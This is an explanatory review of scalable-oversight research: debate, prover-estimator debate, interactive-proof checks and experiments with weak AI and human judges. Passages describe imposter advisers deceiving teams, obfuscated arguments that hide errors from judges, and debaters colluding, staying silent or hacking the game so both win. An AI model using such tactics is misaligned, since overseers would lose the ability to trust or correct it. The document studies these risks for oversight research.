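A proper test would return to the single oracle of Miller and colleagues, with a player and an opponent of equal strength. The experimenters would compare the player's results with no adviser, with an engine known to be honest, and with an engine whose randomly assigned goal the player doesn't know. They would also vary the adviser's lead over the player from perhaps 200 Elo points to 2,000. If the player still did better with the engine of unknown goals than with no adviser as that lead grew, that would be good news for oversight. By the usual statistical standards, telling a 60% win rate from a 50% one takes nearly 400 games in each condition, so the player would probably have to be a machine.

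The dishonest engine would also need to be trained to deceive. An ordinary engine told to recommend bad moves would choose ones that any club player could reject. The odds games showed how far a specially adapted engine can exceed what a standard engine's play would suggest.

Nobody seems to have published such a test. *Under the Influence* (2026) uses a similar design outside chess. Language-model agents browsed websites, merged code and shopped online while a second language model, secretly instructed to be either helpful or malicious, made suggestions. The adviser received the correct solution to each task, so its advantage didn't depend on greater skill.

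Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, came closer in chess itself. Four copies of the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro played as a team against Stockfish, set to a rating of 2200. On each turn, a full-strength Stockfish gave the team four moves, ranging from best to worst, without labelling them. The copies analysed the moves, exchanged recommendations and voted. In some games, one copy was an imposter that argued for a weak move. In others, the researchers warned the team that it might contain an imposter. The paper reports the median final evaluation, in centipawns, over 20 games in each condition.

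| Team | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Four honest copies | +198 | +46.5 |
| One replaced by a weak but honest player | +91 | +64 |
| One imposter, early strategies | −116 | +72 |
| One imposter, strongest strategies | −284.5 | +145 |

Without a warning, even the less effective imposter did about three times as much damage as the weak honest player, so the adviser's goal mattered more than its competence. But this isn't the missing test, because the imposter was the same model as the copies it deceived and had no lead in skill. The imposter's role also passed to a randomly chosen copy each turn, and the copies remembered nothing from earlier turns, so an imposter couldn't build up trust and then betray it.

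The warning helped teams that had an imposter but hurt teams that didn't. Honest copies began accusing each other, and some suspected themselves. Le Mercier and colleagues advise against such warnings, but the break-even rule suggests that whether to give one depends on how common imposters are. If we treat the medians as averages, which gives only a rough estimate, the warning lowers an honest team's result by about 150 centipawns and raises the result of a team with the strongest imposter by about 430. The warning would then help on average whenever the chance of an imposter was above 26%. Against the early strategies, the threshold is 45%.

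Le Mercier and colleagues prefer to have a small separate model read the discussion and silently expel any copy it suspects. In a version where the same copy was the imposter all game, this raised the result against the strongest strategies from −284.5 to +262. The detector had never seen those strategies, but it had learned from thousands of labelled messages by 178 other imposters. An overseer who doesn't know whether any of their advisers has ever lied has no such examples to train a detector on.

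## Debate as a design: relying on what the debaters want

In deception chess, the player had to work out which advisers wanted them to win. Debate avoids this problem because training rewards both AI debaters for winning, so the judge knows what each one wants. The judge may be unable to follow their reasoning, but can expect each debater to attack any false claim the other makes in order to win. A claim that survives is therefore more likely to be true.

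This is an outcome forecast. The judge predicts that a debater would raise a successful objection if it could find one, without knowing what the objection would be. The forecast therefore depends on the debater's competence as well as its goal. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and true claims always survive. If the opponent would refute a false claim 90% of the time, a claim that survives is 91% likely to be true. If the opponent would refute it only 1% of the time, that probability is barely above 50%.

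### How a debate narrows a disagreement

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Both debaters see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making a limited number of short statements, and a judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. Neither debater has to lie, because they choose their own answers and may choose the same one. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues regard as something to test.

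In one of their examples, Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement might have changed the judge's mind, so the debate should continue until one side has nothing left to say that would change it again.

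The debaters follow a single line of argument rather than listing everything relevant to the choice, such as beaches and the weather in February. A debater who abandons that line loses. If Alice switched from Alaska to Hawaii, Bob should win, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska.

Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. The best first move depends on an enormous number of possible continuations, but a single game between two strong players is evidence about which move was better. A beginner can't assess the moves but can check that the players followed the rules and count the score. Debate relies on the debaters settling disputes by playing them out, which Zane wanted to stop the advisers in deception chess from doing.

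Sometimes a judge can check a step without knowing what its terms mean. Suppose the debaters disagree about a proof thousands of pages long, and Alice has named the lemma she says contains the first mistake. They might narrow the dispute to whether a certain "free functor" is unique. Both accept that it is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", and that left adjoints and forgetful functors are unique. A judge who has never heard of functors can still see that Alice is wrong to deny that the free functor is unique. She can't then move on to another lemma, because she has already said where the first mistake is.

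### What a limited judge could decide

To estimate how far this might go, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time. Its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such programs can solve alone. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. It includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger than P.

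Each statement in a debate extends what the judge can decide. If Alice makes one statement x and Bob makes one reply y, Alice can win with optimal play exactly when

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

Here q is the question and H is the judge's program, which outputs 1 if Alice wins. A longer debate alternates more times between "there is" and "for every". Irving and colleagues show that if the debaters play optimally and the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE.

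Their example is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. The correct figures are 97 below 512 and 75 from 512 upwards, so if her figures add up to 173, at least one must be wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong figure, Alice splits it again, and after ten rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check some additions and test whether that number is prime. A range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers would take only 100 rounds.

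Bob can do this only if he knows the correct count for each half. The theorem gives both debaters unlimited computing power, so he always does. Debate between real AI systems also depends on several other assumptions:

- The judge must be good enough to recognise the better argument. People tend to accept bad arguments for conclusions they already believe.
- The debaters must be about equally strong, or the stronger one may tell lies that the weaker one can't refute. Irving and colleagues would use two copies of the same network.
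- Training must bring the debaters close to optimal play and keep them there. Two honest debaters might forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and lying would then start to win again.
- The judge must be able to trust any evidence the debaters reveal. Nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin.
- The debaters must want to beat each other.

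### When nobody can find the false step

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reported on debates between people about physics questions. A dishonest debater could often construct an obfuscated argument, which has a fatal error that is very hard to find.

Suppose Alice supports a false answer with 100 subclaims, all of which must be true for the argument to work. Exactly one is false, but neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob has other reasons to know her answer is wrong, but he has to pick a subclaim to challenge, and a random choice finds the false one 1% of the time. If each subclaim rests on 100 more, with a single false one at the bottom, a random path reaches it once in 10,000 debates on average.

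Bob could tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest debater could say the same about a correct argument with 100 steps. In both cases the judge sees a long argument, one debater who vouches for it and another who can't point to an error. If the judge checked one step, it would almost always be correct, whether or not the whole argument was sound.

Factoring shows how someone can know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. A quick test can establish that a very large number isn't prime without revealing its factors. If Alice claims it is prime, she can divide her case into "it has no factor below X" and "it has no factor above X". Bob knows that at least one of these is false, but he can't reliably tell which one to attack unless he can factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to work, because a judge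 could learn that failing to find a factor proves little. They couldn't find a similar warning sign in the physics arguments.

The proposed recipe for such arguments doesn't require the dishonest debater to know where the error is either. The debater picks a relevant subclaim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They assert it, argue that it supports their answer, and repeat. Eventually they either have a true claim to defend or have accumulated enough false ones to support almost anything.

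Obfuscation can defeat debate even when both debaters want to win as much as the judge supposes. Bob has the right goal and knows the right answer, but he can't find the error in his opponent's argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can rely on debate only for arguments that are small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that they are wrong only if they contain many flaws.

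One way around the problem is for the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form people can judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates of this kind in which the side with the correct answer does better even though its computing power is limited. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this may be impractical because an AI's own reasoning may be short, while a version that people could judge is too long for the AI to produce.

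### Asking the critic for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer require the critic to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, answers a question yes or no. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small opening payment, which is larger on average the more probability Bob gives to her answer. Each round then works as follows:

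1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims, which together imply a new probability for the claim.
4. Alice gains the difference between Bob's old and new probabilities if she got the direction right, and loses it if she got it wrong.
5. She chooses one subclaim for the next round.

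In the last round, a human judgment replaces Bob's new probability. Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. If Bob gave a claim a probability of 0.9, Alice called that too high, and his subclaim probabilities implied 0.6, she would gain 0.3. The stakes grow from round to round.

Now suppose Alice uses the obfuscated argument with 100 subclaims. Bob gives her answer a probability of 0. He says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim therefore has a probability of 0.99, but the probability that all are true is still 0, so Alice gains nothing from comparing his estimates. If she picks a subclaim at random and says that 0.99 is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, for an average gain of zero. To do better, she would need to know something about which subclaim is false. The theorem lets Bob consult Alice's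 strategy when he makes his estimates, so he can use whatever she knows.

But Bob could give the same probabilities if all 100 subclaims were true. Alice would then be right, yet she could gain only 0.01 by correcting any one of his estimates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need a stability condition. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's chance of differing from the truth is at most ε, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε. An argument that needs all 100 subclaims to be true has ρ = 100, because a 1% chance of error in each can add up to a 100% chance that one is false.

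Their example of a more stable argument concerns a drug that two-thirds of studies have found effective. Overturning a quarter of the favourable studies would remove the majority. If each favourable study had a 25% chance of being among those overturned, the majority could be certain to disappear, so ρ is 4. To make the conclusion look false, Bob would have to misstate the probabilities for the favourable studies by an average of 25 percentage points, and Alice can profit from errors that large.

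The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, so that what Alice gains when she finally catches Bob in an error outweighs what she lost earlier. Suppose the argument divides d times before reaching claims a person can judge. If Alice knows the answer to every subclaim and her argument is stable, she can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. If she is sometimes wrong, a Bob with somewhat more computing power can hold her average payoff to

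(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is an error that Bob can reduce by computing more. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider the game in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds as well as he can. If she can nearly always give a stable argument and answer its subclaims, then at equilibrium she answers nearly all questions correctly.

When an argument is unstable, the estimator can still defeat a dishonest prover, but it can also defeat an honest one. This makes the method less useful but no less safe. Mathematical proofs are difficult for the method because one bad step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check mathematical steps and using debate for less precise claims.

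Even with stable arguments, training could take a lot of computation. The number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows in proportion to ρ^d, which is about 1,000 for ρ = 4 and d = 5. The bound on Bob's computation also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so in practice Alice would have to introduce the 100 subclaims a few at a time. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but it constructs him with a procedure that needs the true answers, so training would have to find him some other way.

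An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability incorrectly. Three of the current authors found and fixed the error, and this account follows the corrected version of July 2026. The guarantee still holds only on average over many questions, so a judge can't rely on it to settle any particular debate.

### Checking a single model whatever it wants

An overseer often has only one model to question. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) analyse this situation in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* using interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it has no reason to trust. In their main example, a language model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, picks one at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original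 records.

If there are 100 requirements and the schedule breaks one, a random check will find the problem 1% of the time, as it did with the obfuscated argument. But here the organiser knows that figure in advance and can work out how many successful checks to require. If J is the number of requirements and c is the probability that the organiser carries out a check correctly, a bad schedule passes each check with a probability of at most

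1 − c/J

With J = 100 and c = 0.9, this is 0.991. Limiting the chance of accepting a bad schedule to 5% takes 332 successful checks in a row, since 0.991³³² is just under 0.05. Checking every requirement once would take only 100 checks.

More checks also give the organiser more chances to reject a good schedule by mistake. If any error led to a rejection, a good schedule would have less than one chance in a trillion of passing 332 checks at 90% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this schedule wouldn't fit a realistic limit of 20 checks.

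The method works much better when a single check is likely to expose any error. To test whether a matrix C is the product of A and B, a person can choose a random list of zeros and ones, multiply it by B and then by A, and compare the result with C times the same list. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so a wrong answer passes five checks at most 1 time in 32. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, with some allowance for human mistakes, five checks would accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 91% of the time. Multiplying the matrices directly with the same total effort could accept a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time. These percentages depend on untested assumptions about human accuracy.

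The limit on accepting false claims holds whatever the model wants and however cleverly it answers, because the overseer relies on the structure of the task, not on a forecast of the model's behaviour. Accepting true claims does require a model that reliably supplies the information the overseer asks for. The model's goals could also matter indirectly, because it might present accurate records in a confusing way so that the person makes a mistake. The estimate of human accuracy has to allow for that. The analysis also requires a claim that is definitely true or false and checks with a known chance of exposing an error. Advice on a company's strategy rarely meets these conditions.

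### Correcting for what the overseer believed

Debate and interactive proofs try to improve the overseer's judgment. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, accept that the judgment may be mistaken and try to interpret it correctly. They cite an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand only seemed to grasp the ball because it was in front of it, so people rewarded the wrong behaviour. A training system with a model of these people's beliefs could infer that they valued grasping, and reward that instead.

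Lang and Forré describe behaviour by a list of features and suppose that the overseer gives each feature a positive or negative value. The overseer's rating is the sum of these values, each weighted by how strongly the overseer believes the feature is present. The behaviour's true value is the same sum weighted by how strongly each feature is actually present. Given the ratings and the overseer's beliefs, one can try to solve for the feature values and use them to calculate the behaviour's true value.

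In one of their examples, a programmer rates pieces of code and gives a valid program 4 points without noticing that it contains a security vulnerability. If the programmer never notices any vulnerabilities, the ratings contain no information about how much they dislike them. A training system could even infer that vulnerabilities are desirable. But suppose the programmer notices one in another, otherwise equivalent program and gives it −6. The vulnerability must have lowered the rating by 10 points, so the true value of the first program is also −6. The programmer's mistake does no harm here, because the system can identify what they missed and learn from another case how much it matters.

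This works for every possible behaviour if the overseer's beliefs about the examples they rate vary enough to determine all the values that matter. Lang and Forré call such a model of the overseer's beliefs complete. The model can be richer than the overseer's own concepts, as long as it can represent everything the true model can and is itself complete.

The larger difficulty is that someone has to know that the first program contains a vulnerability, and an overseer much less capable than the AI may be unable to find that out. Lang and Forré propose using large AI models to describe both what happened and what the overseer believed, but they haven't tested this. The overseer would have to trust those models to describe the behaviour accurately, even when a similar system produced it.

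### If the debaters don't want to win

| Design | What the overseer must assume about goals | What else the design needs |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Both debaters want to win | An opponent able to locate false steps, and a judge able to check the last one |
| Prover-estimator debate | Both debaters want the highest payoff | Stable arguments with subclaims the prover can answer |
| Random checks on one model | Nothing, for rejecting false claims; willingness to help, for accepting true ones | Checks with a known chance of exposing an error |
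| Correcting mistaken feedback | Nothing about the system under review, but any AI that describes its behaviour must do so honestly | An adequate model of the overseer's beliefs and enough varied feedback |

Training rewards debaters for winning, but they may still want something else. Suppose both debaters want people to use a program that contains a hidden flaw. The one that should criticise the program says nothing, and the judge takes its silence as a sign that the program is sound. In the example at the start of this section, a claim that survived was 91% likely to be true. If there is a 20% chance that the opponent wants false claims to survive, that figure falls to 78%. Using two copies of the same network keeps the debaters equally strong, but it also makes them likely to share any unintended goal.

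A debater that keeps quiet during training loses the debate and the reward, so training should discourage silence. This protection depends on keeping the game zero-sum. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but warned that they could then agree on lies that are consistent with each other. A debater might also hack the software so that both sides win every time. Its opponent could win by reporting the attempt, but would have little reason to do so if it preferred the hacked game.

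In prover-estimator debate, the consequences of a wrong goal depend on which debater has it. An honest prover with a stable argument can expect its minimum payoff even if the estimator wants something else. But the limit on a dishonest prover's payoff applies only if the estimator tries to keep that payoff down. An estimator that wanted a false answer to succeed could give it a high probability.

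The debaters' goals also matter after training. Irving and colleagues point out that the trained system can answer questions without a debate. The overseer then relies on the system to keep giving the answers that would have won one. A system that told the truth only because it expected an opponent to expose its lies might stop once it noticed that there was no opponent. The overseer could still hold debates on a random sample of answers, but if the opponent were another copy of the same system, it might not want to expose the lies.

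## Debate experiments with judges weaker than the debaters

Irving and colleagues left it to experiments to show whether a judge who knows less than the debaters can tell which of them is right. Researchers have mostly used questions with known answers and counted how often the judge picks the correct one. They compare this with how often the judge is right without help, and how often under consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. In the usual form of consultancy, the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. In open consultancy, the consultant defends whichever answer it thinks is right. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is much like asking one model a question and having to decide whether to accept its answer.

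### Debates about a text the judge can't read

In early experiments with people, Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns about long reading passages didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. Later experiments had better results with longer debates and stronger debaters. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about a text that the judge couldn't see. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of consultancies. Many of the errors in consultancies came from consultants obscuring the relevant evidence. More careful judges could probably have avoided many of the errors in debates, since two of the researchers judged 36 debates and got them all right.

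In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. With the most persuasive debaters, people who hadn't read the text were right 88% of the time, up from 60% without help. Weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. Judges were also more accurate with debate than with consultancy. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model to win debates. This made judges 4 percentage points more accurate, but training a consultant to be convincing didn't improve their accuracy. Both results support the idea behind debate, that a judge can benefit from debaters who want to win as long as they are competing against each other.

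### Missing information and missing skill

The judges in these experiments lacked information. Suppose the question is why a character sold her house. One debater can quote the sentence in which she learns of her brother's debts, and the judge will understand it as well as the debater does. The club player looking at the engine's rook sacrifice instead lacks the skill to see what follows from the position. Nobody can help by quoting the board, because the player can already see all of it.

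The capability gap that matters for overseeing a stronger AI is the judge's lack of skill. Michael and colleagues acknowledged that hiding the text from the judge was a proxy for this lack of skill. They also warned that on some questions both debaters' best arguments might be too complex for the judge to understand.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem but was a weaker model than the debaters. Debate's gains over consultancy were smaller than in the hidden-text experiments. Debate didn't reliably beat letting the judge answer alone, and it could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters. The researchers remained optimistic, partly because they had tested debate only with finished models, not as a training method.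 They also suggested that the judges might do badly because they had been trained to answer questions rather than assess arguments.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps a less skilled judge. A model called the proposer solves a problem, and a second copy, the critic, agrees or disagrees and gives its reasons. A weaker model from the same family then judges whether the solution is correct. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic.

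The logic problems came from ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. The coding problems came from programming contests. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 update by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, added olympiad-level mathematics.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages one score for recognising correct solutions and another for recognising wrong ones. Each score is

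F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For wrong solutions, P is the share of the judge's rejections that are justified, and R, known as recall, is the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejects. Suppose 60.8% of solutions are correct and the judge approves everything. Its accuracy is 60.8%, but its F1 is 0.756 for correct solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.378.

| Task (problems) | Proposer and critic / judge | Solution alone | Solution and proposer's defence | Solution and critic's first message | Full debate |
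|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (120) | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic (119) | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code (976) | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code (975) | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code (988) | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
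| Mathematics (738) | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics (721) | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics (745) | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate beat consultancy in five of the eight rows, but in mathematics consultancy was a weak baseline. The proposer's defence persuaded judges to accept wrong answers there, so every judge did worse than when it saw the solution alone. For the gpt-oss judge in mathematics, debate improved on consultancy only by reversing this decline. Compared with the solution alone, the critic's first message clearly helped in four rows, raising macro-F1 by 0.07 to 0.19.

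Debate improved on consultancy mostly because judges rejected more wrong solutions. In the two logic pairings and the larger Qwen pairing on code, debate reduced the share of wrong solutions that judges approved by 7 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected about as many correct ones as under consultancy. A critic could point to an input on which a program failed, or to a grid that contradicted the proposer's rule. The debate after the critic's first message added very little. In these three pairings, judges who saw only that message reached the same verdict as those who saw the full debate in 94–99% of cases.

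Debate's advantage over consultancy depends on how much better the critic is than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35B judge on code with the 122B model they used as the critic, the advantage fell from 14 points to 3. The debate score hardly changed, but the stronger judge did much better without a critic. Giving the 35B judge a simpler prompt also cut the advantage, from 14 points to 7, again by improving the judge's performance in consultancy.

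Elasky and colleagues also think a judge needs some minimum ability to benefit from a critic. That ability can't just be skill at solving the problems. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles by itself, against 62.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but gained a lot from the critic. On code, gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the problems, against 68% for the larger gpt-oss model, and gained nothing. The puzzles come with worked examples, so a judge that could never have found the rule can still test a proposed rule against them. A wide gap in solving ability may therefore be manageable if the judge can still check answers. There are too few pairings to separate the ability to check from general capability.

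### Checking an objection or taking the critic's word

A judge can use a critic's objection as a pointer to something to check, or as testimony. If the critic says that a program crashes when given an empty list, the judge can trace what the program does with that input. Or the judge can simply take into account that the critic disagrees and sounds confident.

Elasky and colleagues reviewed samples of correct verdicts to see whether judges had worked anything out themselves. In the three pairings where debate helped on code and logic, judges did so in 91–100% of full debates. In the two code pairings where it didn't help, the critic's presence seems to have discouraged checking. The gpt-oss judge checked in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and the smallest Qwen judge's rate fell from 67% to 53%. Both judges tended to summarise the critic's objection without testing it.

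Even the judges that checked may have relied heavily on the critic. On code, the 35B judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is unsurprising, since the problems that mislead a critic are probably harder. But in their update, Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge often simply accepted the critic's verdict, although it had been instructed to solve the problem independently and treat both sides sceptically. Judges and critics from the same family may also miss the same errors.

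In the three pairings where debate helped on code and logic, the judge's final macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's own, so an overseer who adopted the critic's verdict would have done about as well. Deferring to the critic is useful if the critic is honest, and these critics had no incentive to mislead because they were free to agree with the proposer. Julian Michael, who worked on the hidden-text debates, objected that such a system sounded more like a grader with extra scaffolding than an adversarial debate, and Elasky and colleagues agreed that it wasn't adversarial. The experiment shows how a weaker judge can benefit from a more competent critic, but not what happens when the critic tries to mislead the judge.

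Checking can also fail when the judge can check only a little. An independent researcher tested this with debates about three invented continents, each described in about a page of text that the judge couldn't see. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated, one of them defending a wrong answer. The judge could ask another copy, which had the description, whether the text supported particular claims. The table gives the share of 318 debates that the dishonest side won.

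| Questions the judge could ask | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

The larger judge usually went wrong by asking about something true, or nearly true, that the honest debater had said. The fact-checker answered "no" because the text didn't state it exactly, and the judge then trusted the honest debater less. A better fact-checker might prevent this error. The smaller judge more often confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and concluded that the rest of the argument was good too, a mistake a person could easily make. When the larger judge could ask 20 questions, it made no mistakes in 39 debates.

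These judges lacked information as well as skill, and the 70B judge's 98% accuracy without checks suggests that the wrong answers were fairly easy to spot. But the smaller judge's error would matter just as much in a test of skill. A judge who can verify a statement but can't tell whether it is relevant to the conclusion may trust a debater for the wrong reason.

### People and AI models as judges

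Most of the recent experiments use weaker AI models as judges because people are slow and expensive. Their results help predict human oversight only if the models respond to debate as people do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI judges directly in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic airliners. Judges chose the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

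The experiments involved 507 people. Among the 92 who read a debate and then judged alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 people) to 57.6% (53 people). Among those who questioned a consultant instead, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but that group started below chance (50%). With groups this small, its final score isn't significantly better than chance or the consultancy group's score. Another group read debates and then discussed them with other participants, and its accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0%. The two debate groups together averaged 61.3%, which is stronger evidence that people who read debates did better than chance.

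Judges' confidence was also somewhat informative. Among those who were at least 75% confident after the debate, 74% were right. A vote among several people, weighted by confidence, was right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before the debates. Group discussion added nothing to what people had gained by reading the debate.

The AI judges started from a very different position.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
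|---|---|---|
| People judging alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the AI judges in the table, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma-3-4B's loss were statistically significant. The larger models probably knew most of the facts already, so they had little to learn from a debate. To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a false view of the topic but to revise it if given good reasons. Under this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it. It may have kept the false view because it was told to hold it, which isn't much like human stubbornness.

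AI judges can be more accurate than people. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, gave models the demographic profiles and COVID-19 beliefs of particular groups. With debate, these models were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for human judges. This is encouraging for anyone who wants an AI overseer, but it doesn't make the models good substitutes for people in an experiment. Testing a model that could already answer correctly can't show how much a debate would help someone who couldn't.

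The human results also have less to do with a skill gap than they might seem to, because participants lacked facts about obscure subjects, which the debaters supplied, and didn't have to follow a long calculation. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. If so, their human result resembles the earlier ones with hidden texts.

When questions require expertise, people often defer to the model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with a language model did better than either alone. They suspect that participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Suppose someone knows 30% of the answers and the model gets 75% right on every kind of question. Their combined score is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.75, or 82.5%, which is higher than the model's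 score even though the person hasn't caught any of its errors on unfamiliar questions. Once the model can correctly answer every question the person can, the advantage disappears, and all the remaining errors are ones the person can't recognise.

Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people difficult questions and let them talk to GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and the people using it were right 69% of the time. Those who also read a short argument for each answer scored 73%, which wasn't significantly different from the model. In a longer experiment, 106 freelancers checked GPT-4's answers online on subjects including surgery and contract law. Checking made the freelancers more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones, which shows that people given time and sources won't necessarily check an answer well. Recchia and colleagues tested only simple methods, though, and don't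 take their results as evidence against longer debates.

### Letting the advisers settle the question themselves

If the judge can't follow the advisers' argument, the advisers might be able to resolve their disagreement themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested a method in which two AI advisers who disagree look for the crux, the premise or step on which their answers depend. After each exchange, either adviser can switch to the other's answer. In the debates used for comparison, both had to defend their original answers for five turns.

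Jiang and colleagues used 620 multiple-choice questions, graduate-level or harder, for which exactly one of two advisers initially gave the right answer. The adviser pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges in the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were much weaker.

| Method | Judge's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
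| Separate arguments from both advisers | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always choosing the more accurate adviser's answer | 64.6% |

On average, these judges showed no ability to tell which debater was right. Debate more than doubled the judge's accuracy, but the debaters had narrowed the choice to two answers, one of them correct, and guessing at random between those would have scored 50%. Reading two separate arguments worked better than reading a debate. The last row is calculated from the advisers' individual scores and would require the judge to know which adviser was more accurate on these questions. A judge who knew this could have ignored all the arguments and still beaten every method on average.

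Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of advisers, judge and question set. To test whether this depended on the judge's skill, Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a stronger judge for the GPT-4o and Claude pair, and ranked the three judges by their unaided scores. Disagreement resolution scored 6.3 points higher than debate for the weakest judges, but 3.7 points lower for the middle judges and 2.8 points lower for the strongest. These figures compare the two methods, so they don't mean that stronger judges did worse with help than without it. A more capable judge may learn from a conflict that only confuses a weaker one.

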